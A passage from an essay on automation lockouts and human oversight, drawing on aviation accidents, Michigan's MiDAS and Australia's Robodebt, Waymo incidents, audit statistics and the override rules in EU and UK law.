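An aircraft normally meets these conditions almost as soon as it lands, but Lufthansa flight 2904 did not when it landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Other crews had reported sudden changes in the wind, so the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual allowed. They also banked slightly to the right because they expected a crosswind, but by then the wind was largely behind them. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left wheels did not press firmly on the ground until nine seconds later, when the aircraft had travelled another 755 metres.

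During those nine seconds, the pilots tried the brakes and selected full reverse thrust, but nothing happened. The spoilers and reversers deployed only after the left landing gear took its load. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died.

According to the report, the crew could not override the lockout to operate the spoilers or reverse thrust, even in an emergency. The pilots could have switched the wheel brakes to an alternative mode by turning off the anti-skid system, but on a wet runway this might have locked the wheels. They could also have abandoned the landing, and the report criticises them for trying only to brake.

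A rough calculation suggests that the aircraft would have stopped in time without the lockout. To stop from 72 knots, it would have needed roughly another 330 metres at the average deceleration in the report, about 2.1 metres per second squared, or about 490 metres at the lower rate it achieved near the end of the wet runway. It travelled 755 metres during the nine-second wait. However, this assumes that the devices would have worked nearly as well before the aircraft had settled on its wheels.

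The aircraft's instruments showed a tailwind above the permitted limit, which was an early sign of trouble for the crew. Signs of the design problem would have been harder to see, but an airline could have looked for them without waiting for an accident. Flight recorders store the time between the first wheel touching down and the spoilers rising, so the airline could have checked for ordinary landings in which that gap was unusually long.

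Removing the lock would have brought back the danger it prevented. A better remedy is to release the devices in stages. Later A320s raise their spoilers slightly when the pilot selects reverse thrust and only one main landing gear has taken its load. This reduces lift and presses the other wheels down, which meets the condition for full braking. If the computer wrongly registers the aircraft as on the ground, a small spoiler movement is much less dangerous than full reverse thrust, so the system can reasonably require less evidence before allowing it.

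### An automatic action unknown to the crew

On 27 December 1991, a Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) MD-81 took off from Stockholm with clear ice on its wings. As the aircraft left the ground, the ice broke off and damaged both engines. About 25 seconds later, the right engine began to surge, meaning the airflow through it repeatedly broke down with loud bangs. A pilot can usually stop the surging by reducing power. The captain reduced power on the right engine a little, but an automatic system he had never heard of was increasing it on both.

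The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993) describes how this happened. Some airlines reduce power soon after take-off to limit noise. If one engine then fails, the other may not produce enough thrust at reduced power to keep the aircraft climbing. The manufacturer had therefore added automatic thrust restoration, which compares the two engines and moves the throttles forward when one seems to have failed. It acted when the engines differed by at least 0.25 in pressure ratio, a measure of thrust, and at least 7 percentage points in fan speed. The first surge produced differences of 0.29 and 19 points.

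The same mechanism moved both throttles, so the system also sent more fuel to the engine that was already malfunctioning. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81*, the designers had assumed this was harmless because a dead engine does not respond to its throttle. But more fuel makes a surging engine surge harder. The left engine started to surge as its power rose, and both engines were dead 78 seconds after the pilot first raised the nose. The captain landed in a field, where the aircraft broke into three pieces, but all 129 people on board survived.

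The pilots could always move the throttles by hand or disconnect the automatic control with a switch on either lever, so they were not locked out. But nobody at SAS knew about the restoration system, so the pilots had no training for it. No dedicated lamp showed that it had started. They could have noticed a small change on two displays and the levers moving slowly forward, but the plane was in cloud, the instruments they were looking at were vibrating, and the engine was banging.

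The Swedish investigators concluded that the engines would probably have kept running if the pilots had reduced power enough on the right engine and not changed it on the left. But they mainly blamed the accident on the airline's poor procedures for finding ice, and they noted that the pilots had not been trained to recognise engine surges.

SAS already had two of the manufacturer's manuals that described the system. One described it under a heading about cutting power to reduce noise, a procedure SAS did not use, and the other under a heading about selecting the autopilot's take-off mode. Airlines are supposed to know what is in these manuals, so the investigators held SAS responsible. But neither heading mentioned engine failure, and a designer shouldn't rely on every customer to find such a description, especially when the system is active on all aircraft. The investigators wanted airlines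 that didn't use the noise procedure to be able to switch the system off. US regulators required a new procedure for engine surges, in which the first step was to disconnect the automatic throttles. A clear announcement in the cockpit would also have helped, as would a mechanism that could add power to the healthy engine alone.

### One error repeated across thousands of people

A clerk who misunderstands a rule makes mistakes in the cases on her desk. If an agency puts the same misunderstanding into software, it affects everyone the rule covers, and the errors can build up for years because they look consistent.

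In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to identify people who had obtained benefits by fraud. MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and gave her ten days to reply. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* explains that the questionnaire often went to an online mailbox she had no reason to check. A letter then told her of the fraud finding, and after a 30-day appeal period the system began taking money from her wages and tax refunds. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. In many cases, no staff member ever looked at the file.

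The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fraud determinations automatically in August 2015 and later reviewed old cases. The figures for fully automated decisions come from the Associated Press (2017). The figures for decisions with some staff involvement come from the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covered about half of those decisions.

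| Who made the fraud determination | Cases reviewed | Overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 48% |

These figures are the shares of accusations that were wrong, not the machine's error rate over all claims. If the software examined a million claims and wrongly accused 20,000 people, it would be wrong about 2% of the claims even if almost every accusation were false. An agency that looked only at the 2% might think the system worked well.

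The table's error rate is about half as high for cases with human involvement, but this doesn't tell us how much staff helped, because the two groups of cases may have been different from the start. Suppose the software's accusations were equally likely to be false in both groups, and staff kept all the correct ones. To bring the share of false accusations down to 48%, staff would have had to discard about 94% of the false ones. To end up with the group's 28,000 cases, they would have had to discard nearly 200,000 accusations in less than two years. It is more plausible that staff dealt with different cases.

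The officials' involvement was nowhere near enough, since almost half of the people they helped to accuse should not have been accused. In 72% of the reversals in this group, the agency had relied on averages of quarterly wages. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports wages of $6,000. Averaged over 13 weeks, this is about $460 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed to be unemployed. An official who sees only the average will make the same mistake as the software, so adding one to the process does little to prevent it.

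The agency made more than 26,000 fraud findings in 2014, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015). This jump was an early warning that the new system might be making false findings, though a manager could have read it as proof that the system was good at catching fraud. Checking a few dozen files would have shown which was true. When staff re-examined 7,328 flagged cases in 2015, they confirmed fraud in only 8%, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015).

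The full review ended in August 2017. It covered 62,784 cases that people had not appealed, and reversed nearly 70% of them, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The state returned $20.8 million and later agreed to a further $20 million settlement, for which the affected residents had waited nearly nine years. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

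Weekly wage records would have prevented many of these errors. A rule that the software could clear people but not accuse them would have done so too, much as New Zealand's accident-compensation system can accept claims but not decline them. Staff would then have had to establish fraud from the original evidence, and they would have phoned claimants who were slow to reply instead of penalizing them.

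Australia made a similar mistake with its Robodebt scheme. Between 2015 and 2019, the government spread people's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded repayment of benefits when the average did not match what they had reported. It wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. From 2017, tribunal members rejected debts based on averages, but the department neither appealed those decisions nor stopped the scheme. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

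Software can also become wrong without anyone changing it. In August 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that an automated system for enforcing job seekers' obligations had cancelled the income support of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. A change in the law had given officials discretion over whether to cancel, but the system still applied the old rule. An accuracy test based on that rule would have shown no errors.

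### People who work around the barrier

An unreliable machine also changes how people behave. In *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) call the neglect of automation that could help "disuse" and identify false alarms as a common cause. Someone who has seen a machine make obvious mistakes may ignore it, switch it off or redo its work. A lockout is supposed to prevent this, but the operator usually has more time and opportunity to find a workaround than the designer had to anticipate it.

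In January 1987, three Conrail locomotives passed a stop signal near Chase, Maryland, and rolled into the path of an Amtrak passenger train. Sixteen people died. A whistle in the cab should have alerted the crew to the signals, but someone had silenced it with nothing more than tape. The crew had also been smoking marijuana, so the silent whistle only partly explains the crash.

Workers also bypass actual lockouts. Many factory machines stop when someone opens a guard. In a 2006 survey, Germany's industrial accident insurers estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, at least some of the time. A worker who needs to see the tool while adjusting it may have no other practical way to do the job. A slow-speed mode for adjustments might solve that problem, but firmer locks and stricter punishments would not.

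Office staff are more likely to duplicate a locked function than to disable it. Suppose a clerk doesn't trust the software that calculates payments, so she recalculates each one on a spreadsheet. She is again monitoring a machine that is usually right, with the weaknesses that the lockout was meant to avoid. Unlike an official checker, she may not have all the data the software used, so when the figures differ she can't tell which is wrong, and she can't correct the payment even if she is sure. The checking also leaves her less time for the parts of the case she is still responsible for.

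The organisation then pays for a human check and gets almost none of its benefit. It may not know the check exists, because staff who break the rules have a reason to keep quiet. If managers ban the spreadsheets, they may lose the only evidence that the calculation has gone wrong.

People bypass even reliable machines that slow them down, and they may judge a machine by a few memorable errors, so a workaround doesn't prove that the machine is unreliable. Managers can start by checking what staff did in these cases against the correct answers. If staff were usually right, the function should never have been locked. If they were usually wrong, showing them these results may increase their trust more than telling them again to leave the machine alone.

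### What accidents leave out

Accidents are a biased sample, so these cases alone don't show that designers should give people an override and let them use it. A lockout that fails may cause a crash that is officially investigated, but a lockout that prevents a fatal mistake is less likely to be recorded because the flight ends normally.

| What happens | The trace it usually leaves |
|---|---|
| The machine is wrong and a lockout stops anyone from correcting it | An accident or a scandal |
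| The machine is right and a lockout stops someone from interfering | A blocked action that nobody examines |
| The machine is wrong and someone overrides it | An incident report, if anyone files one |
| The machine is right and someone overrides it | An accident or a scandal |

To judge a lockout, a designer needs to know how often each of the four cases happens, or would happen under the alternative design. Investigators mostly see cases from the top and bottom rows. The Warsaw overrun is in the top row and the Three Mile Island meltdown is in the bottom one, so a writer can make either policy look reckless by choosing which accidents to cite. The earlier Lion Air flight, in the third row, would have attracted little attention if the same aircraft had not crashed on its next flight.

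Counting uneventful uses helps put a failure in proportion. The Qantas accident was the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours, while the 737 MAX had two fatal crashes in roughly half a million flights. These figures use different units and describe different aircraft, but the gap is so large that the MAX clearly had a much more serious problem. The figures cover only failures, not the accidents that the same functions may have prevented.

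Accident reports also differ in what they count as a cause. According to the University of Bielefeld, a later analysis of the Warsaw accident by Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin identified basic causal factors that appeared in the body of the official report but not in its list of probable causes. Anyone using only the official lists to count how often automation was to blame would have missed these factors.

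A single accident can still justify a change if the change gives up almost none of the machine's benefits. Making MCAS compare two sensors already on the aircraft was justified without knowing how many stalls it had prevented. The braking lock at Warsaw is harder to judge, because removing it would have helped that crew but might have killed others by letting the spoilers or reversers deploy in the air. One overrun isn't enough to tell which danger is greater.

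An organisation can collect some of the missing evidence by recording every action that its lockout blocks. To find out whether the person or the machine was right, engineers can replay a sample of the blocked actions in a simulator, or an official can decide the same cases again from scratch. The record will still omit people who knew the function was locked and never tried to intervene.

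## Detecting errors and stopping the system when operators cannot

An operator can notice that something is wrong and switch the machine off. A lockout takes away her power to intervene, and she will probably stop watching too, so another person or system has to detect errors and stop the machine. A second computer can check the machine's output within a fraction of a second. Audits and appeals take days or months, but they can find errors that no programmer thought to check for.

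### Making failures obvious

Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". People's performance tends to decline gradually under strain, and engineers often listed this as an advantage of people over machines. Bainbridge thought computers should not copy this, because a gradual decline is hard to notice.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as the autopilot did on the China Airlines 747. Bainbridge therefore wanted automation to monitor for unusual control movements as well as wrong results. For example, an alarm in a plant could sound when a valve keeps opening further to hold a leaking tank at a steady level. She also supported wiring the most important gauges directly to the plant, so that operators could still read them if the computer failed.

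The same choice arises in an office when a claims program loses its connection to the records of past claims. The program can stop, and staff will notice the queue by lunchtime, or it can fill the gap with a default value and send out wrong decisions all day in the usual format. But a program can fail visibly only if it can detect the fault, and the Australian system that kept applying a repealed rule to job seekers had no malfunction to detect.

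### Channels that compare answers

Engineers often detect faults by running two channels, each with its own sensor and computer, and comparing the answers. If the channels disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison can't show which, so the system has to stop or pass the case to a person. A system with three channels can follow the majority and keep running. Two channels may therefore be enough for a train, because it can stop, but an aircraft's flight controls usually need more.

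Suppose two programs decide the same 10,000 claims a day and each gets 10 wrong. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 20 claims, and staff who settle those 20 correctly prevent every error. If they make four of the same mistakes, they disagree on only 12 claims, and the four shared errors get through. Two programs that read the same mistaken form will make the same mistake however different their code is, so a separate source of data may help more than separate code.

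A system with three channels should also report when one fails, even though the system still works normally. Otherwise maintenance staff may not find out until a second channel fails and the remaining two disagree.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), suggested that a tool may not need formal qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If people rely on unverified outputs, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Requiring independent verification instead moves much of the burden of proof from the tool to whatever checks its outputs, which helps most when the checker is much simpler than the tool.

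### A simple checker with a proven fallback

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, is built on that idea. It pairs a complex controller that engineers cannot prove safe with a simple one that they can prove safe. Before each command from the complex controller takes effect, a checker calculates whether the simple controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If it could, the command goes through, and otherwise the simple controller takes over.

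Consider a car moving at speed v towards an obstacle at distance D. The plain controller can only brake, with deceleration b. The checker runs every T seconds, and between checks the complex controller could at worst accelerate at a rate a. It may keep control only if

D > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

The right-hand side is the distance the car covers before the next check plus the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with b = 5 m/s², a = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 seconds, the total is about 43 metres, so the car brakes if the obstacle is closer than that.

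The checker does not depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof. The F-16's ground collision system works similarly, with a pilot in place of the complex controller.

The proof holds only if its inputs are correct. If the car's cameras miss the obstacle, D is wrong and the checker allows a collision. On a wet road, b might be 3 m/s² instead of 5, which raises the stopping distance to about 70 metres. If engineers always assume a wet road, the car brakes for many obstacles that the complex controller would have handled smoothly.

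A checker also needs a rule that someone can write down. A benefits agency could block any fraud accusation that isn't supported by a weekly wage record, but a rule for whether an accident could plausibly have caused an injury would be much harder to write.

### Limits on when the machine may act

An organisation can also show that the machine works in certain conditions and restrict it to those. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what the boundaries of this operational domain are and what the system should not be used for. New Zealand's accident-compensation agency sets such a limit by requiring that claims with rare diagnoses go to staff.

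In April 2026, Waymo restricted where its driverless taxis could drive as a stopgap. One of its empty cars had detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, and had driven on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It had no final remedy yet, according to its filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The new restrictions may have been too loose. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

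An operating limit works only if something can detect when the machine has reached it. A weather forecast can show that a storm is coming, and a list of planned closures can show where there will be roadworks. Software that has to detect for itself that a scene is unfamiliar may fail to do so for the same reason that it misunderstands the scene.

### What a random audit can find

In a random audit, people outside the live process re-examine a sample of the machine's decisions. They have more time than an operator and no queue to clear, but they find errors only after the decisions have taken effect.

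Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions a day and auditors check 1% of them, or 100. A fault then raises the error rate to 0.5%, or 50 errors a day. The chance that n audited cases contain no error is 0.995ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 598. Auditors therefore need about six days for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and by then the machine has made about 300 errors. On average, they find the first error after 200 audited cases, which takes two days, and by then the machine has made about 100 errors.

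The table shows what audits of other sizes would achieve, assuming an auditor spends ten minutes on each case and works eight hours a day.

| Share audited | Cases audited a day | Auditors needed | Time for a 95% chance of finding an error | Errors made by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.2 | 60 days | 3,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 6 days | 300 |
| 5% | 500 | 10 | 1.2 days | 60 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 21 | 0.6 days | 30 |

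The number of errors made before detection, shown in the last column, hardly depends on the error rate. By the rule of three, auditors need to check about 3/p cases to find an error when the error rate is p. If they check a share s of all decisions, the machine makes about 3/(p × s) decisions in that time, of which about 3/s are wrong. If a fault raised the error rate to 5%, auditors would find it in less than a day, but the machine would already have made about 300 errors. An organisation can therefore choose what share of decisions to audit by deciding how many errors it could tolerate before detection.

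New Zealand's accident-compensation agency checked about 650 of roughly 23,000 automatic acceptances a week, or just under 3%. At that rate, a new fault would produce about 100 wrong acceptances before the auditors had a 95% chance of seeing one.

Finding one error does not show that the error rate has risen, because most machines routinely make a few errors. If the normal rate is 0.1%, there is a 45% chance of at least one error in 600 cases audited over six days. If the organisation waited for three errors in six days before raising an alarm, it would get a false alarm in about 2% of six-day periods, but it would have only a 58% chance of detecting a jump to 0.5% within the first six days.

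Auditors can find some faults faster by choosing cases where they expect trouble. Suppose 1,000 of the daily claims arrive on a new form, and these contain 40 of the day's 50 errors. If auditors use all 100 of their daily audits on the new form, they have a 95% chance of finding an error within the first 74, in less than a day. But if the fault lies elsewhere, they will never find it. Auditors can compromise by checking 80 claims on the new form and 20 drawn at random from all claims. At 20 cases a day, the random sample would take a month to reveal a 0.5% error rate, but it covers faults that nobody expected.

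Auditors also become complacent, because the machine they are checking is nearly always right. If they recognise only 60% of the errors they see, they must audit 998 cases instead of 598, and the machine makes about 500 errors in the meantime. Hiding the machine's answer and planting errors can help auditors, as they do other checkers. Auditors also need evidence that the machine did not have, such as later medical records.

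### Appeals from the people affected

People who receive a wrong decision often know facts that neither the machine nor the auditor has. Suppose the faulty machine wrongly refuses 50 people a day and one in ten appeals. Appeals then reveal five errors a day, while the 1% audit finds one every two days. But if people take three weeks to appeal, the machine makes more than 1,000 errors before the first appeal arrives.

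Appeals also miss some kinds of error. People do not appeal when they receive money they were not owed, and a patient whose scan the software wrongly cleared does not know there is anything to appeal. Appeals may also be few because people never saw the agency's messages, as happened with many of the questionnaires MiDAS sent.

An agency that only corrects wrong decisions one by one, as appeals succeed, can leave the fault that caused them in place for years, as happened with Robodebt. It also needs to sort the successful appeals by the cause of the error and send the results to someone who can change or stop the system.

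### Someone who can withdraw the system

One named person should have the power to stop the system without anyone's permission. That person needs to receive the audit and appeal results directly and know in advance which results require a stop. Without a rule set beforehand, they have to weigh the visible backlog a stop would create against errors that may be coincidental, and they may wait too long.

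At Waymo, a committee can restrict where the cars drive. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes two occasions when it did so. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones a total of six times. The company's Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until extra precautions were in place. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under construction, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. A separate Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June.

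The committee acted a day after the May incidents, while the recall decision took three weeks. That delay is a good reason to separate the power to pause from the slower work of finding out what went wrong. Deciding when to resume proved harder. Waymo's cars returned to freeways on 25 June with new software, and on 5 November three of them entered a closed section of US Route 101. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on another freeway. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

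California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped using freeways elsewhere. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police officers directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

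An earlier correction may have failed as well. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

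Restarting should therefore require more evidence than stopping, and the approval of someone who is not responsible for getting the service running again. The organisation can also audit more decisions for the first few weeks after restarting. In the earlier example, checking 10% of decisions instead of 1% would limit the errors from a failed correction to about 30.

### Systems with and without a safe state

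The person who stops a system needs to know what will happen next. A safe state is one the system can enter without causing harm when something fails. A stopped train is usually in a safe state, and an agency that pauses debt collection loses little. But an agency that stops paying benefits may leave people without food. A better safe state for that system is to keep paying everyone last month's amount and correct the differences later.

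Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended doing it automatically. An aircraft in flight has no such option, because it has to keep flying until it can land. For processes like this, she based the choice on how much time there is:

- If the process can run by itself for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand.
- If there is less time, operators can gain some with responses they have practised until they are automatic. This requires frequent training on a realistic simulator.
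- If the failure takes only seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

Whether a state is safe can also depend on the surroundings. A car that stops in a quiet street does little harm, but one that stops on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station may be dangerous.

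### What people can do about a driverless car

A passenger in a Waymo can call the company's support staff or ask the car to pull over, but can't steer or brake. In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in one when it drove through a freeway construction zone with police chasing it. Slade told CBS News that the car sped up and that he thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway by itself.

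Waymo's remote staff can't drive the cars either. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that they do not continuously watch any car. They answer questions from the software, which can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Some US-based staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but Waymo said that this had never happened outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

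Other companies set different limits on what remote staff can do. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows no remote driving. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). All seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their staff help the vehicles.

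Remote assistance of this kind can help when a car's software registers uncertainty, but it is a poor safeguard against errors the software does not detect. Software that fails to recognise a construction zone will not request help with it. Remote staff can also give bad advice. Every company told the senator that its software would reject dangerous guidance, but federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

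### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut off about 30% of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

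More than 1,500 Waymos stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by San Francisco's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least one stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at a substation. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

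A small remote team is enough only while cars need help at different times. If 1,500 cars had asked for help at once, all 70 of the staff on duty in February 2026 had been available, and each request had taken two minutes, the last car would have waited about 43 minutes. The power cut caused both the need for help and the shortage of it, much as two channels meant to check each other both miss an error they share.

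Stopping was also a safe state for one car but not for hundreds. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, noted in a comment that some stopped cars blocked others, so clearing the streets could require moving them in a particular order. This is difficult if the software and the remote staff handle each car separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake. This is a sensible test because an earthquake could cut power, damage roads and overload the phone network that remote assistance depends on.

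Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This shortens the queue by removing some of the human checks. Its effect on safety depends on how often the staff's answers used to change what a car did, which Waymo has not published.

### Keeping a fallback in practice

When someone takes a machine out of service, staff who have been locked out of its task for years can't readily take over, because they are out of practice and lack a sense of what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation.

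She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general problem-solving. She concluded that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because it rarely needs operators to step in. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields three decades later and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that these problems remained.

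Practice does not help if there are too few staff. New Zealand's software accepted 1.18 million claims in its first year, or about 4,700 per working day. If each claim took a clerk ten minutes, replacing the software would take about 100 full-time clerks. An agency is unlikely to keep 100 people in reserve, so it needs an automated backup, such as the previous version of the software or a short list of rules that accepts only the most obvious claims. Staff can then handle the urgent claims that remain and leave the others until later. The backup must not share the fault, so the previous version is no use if the error predates the current version.

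An agency can keep some staff in practice by having them decide a random 2% of ordinary claims, or 200 of the 10,000 a day in the example, without seeing the machine's answer. The machine can decide the same claims in the background so that auditors can examine every disagreement. To test the whole fallback, the agency can switch off the software for a full day when nothing is wrong and count the claims still waiting that evening.

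## What the law allows and who is responsible

Even a reliable, well-audited system may be illegal if nobody can override it, depending largely on the sector. US nuclear rules require operators to be temporarily locked out of a reactor's protective actions, while European law on high-risk AI requires that somebody can override the machine. Road traffic law long required drivers to stay in control, but has allowed exceptions since 2016.

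### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation. She must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

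A lockout could probably comply with Article 14 if it bars the operator but not the overseer. The article gives these powers to whoever the organisation assigns to oversight, who need not be the clerk working alongside the software. The word "reverse" suggests that a later correction can count, at least where the delay does no lasting harm. An agency could therefore stop its clerks from changing automated decisions, as long as a supervisor can change them the next morning. The Act also requires the organisation to give the overseer training, support and real authority, so relying on one supervisor who has no time to review decisions would be hard to defend.

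Similarly, an organisation can hide a system's outputs from the operator but not from the overseer, who must be able to interpret them.

It is less clear whether the power to switch off the whole system would be enough. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, distinguishes between monitoring a particular automated process and keeping only general control over whether to use the system. Both approaches allow full automation, but under the second nobody can correct an individual output, which is hard to reconcile with the words "in any particular situation".

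The Act rules out a lockout almost entirely for some systems. If software identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is who she claims to be.

Article 14 does not apply to some other systems. The Act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, so it would probably not have covered the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme. It also exempts some AI that performs a narrow procedural task, unless the AI profiles people. A designer might therefore move d3 out of the high-risk category by dividing a task finely enough. This makes sense if d3 sorts documents by type, but not if it effectively decides the case.

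The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use on those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that starts using a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore lock its staff out of it and stay outside Article 14 until it significantly changes the design, which gives it a reason not to improve the tool.

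Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, cars, trains or, since the Omnibus, machinery. Their own safety rules apply instead. Aviation regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules, and the European Commission must write matching requirements for machinery, to apply by August 2028.

### Automated decisions about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to systems that process personal data, whether they use AI or simple rules. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract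 or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

A lockout makes it more likely that Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who passes on a result she cannot change does not meet that test.

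Dividing the task between an official and a machine may not avoid Article 22 either. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a case stays within Article 22 even when an official decides d0, d1 and d2, if d3 usually settles the outcome.

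Software that can only approve requests, like the claims system at New Zealand's accident-compensation agency, causes fewer problems. Article 22 does not distinguish between favorable and unfavorable decisions, but people whose requests are approved have little reason to complain.

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, an organisation can let software make significant decisions alone in most circumstances. It must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide a person who can intervene. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so a British version of New Zealand's claims system would still need explicit consent or legal authority.

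An organisation in the EU needs a specific legal ground before it lets software make a significant decision alone, while one in the UK often needs only to give the people affected a working way to reach a human afterwards.

### EASA's levels for aircraft

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. The levels below come from Issue 02 of its guidance on machine learning, published in 2024.

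| Level | Who decides and acts | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user, with help from the AI | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 2 | The AI can choose and carry out actions under the user's direction | Can override the AI at any time |
| 3A | The AI has full authority | Monitors it remotely |
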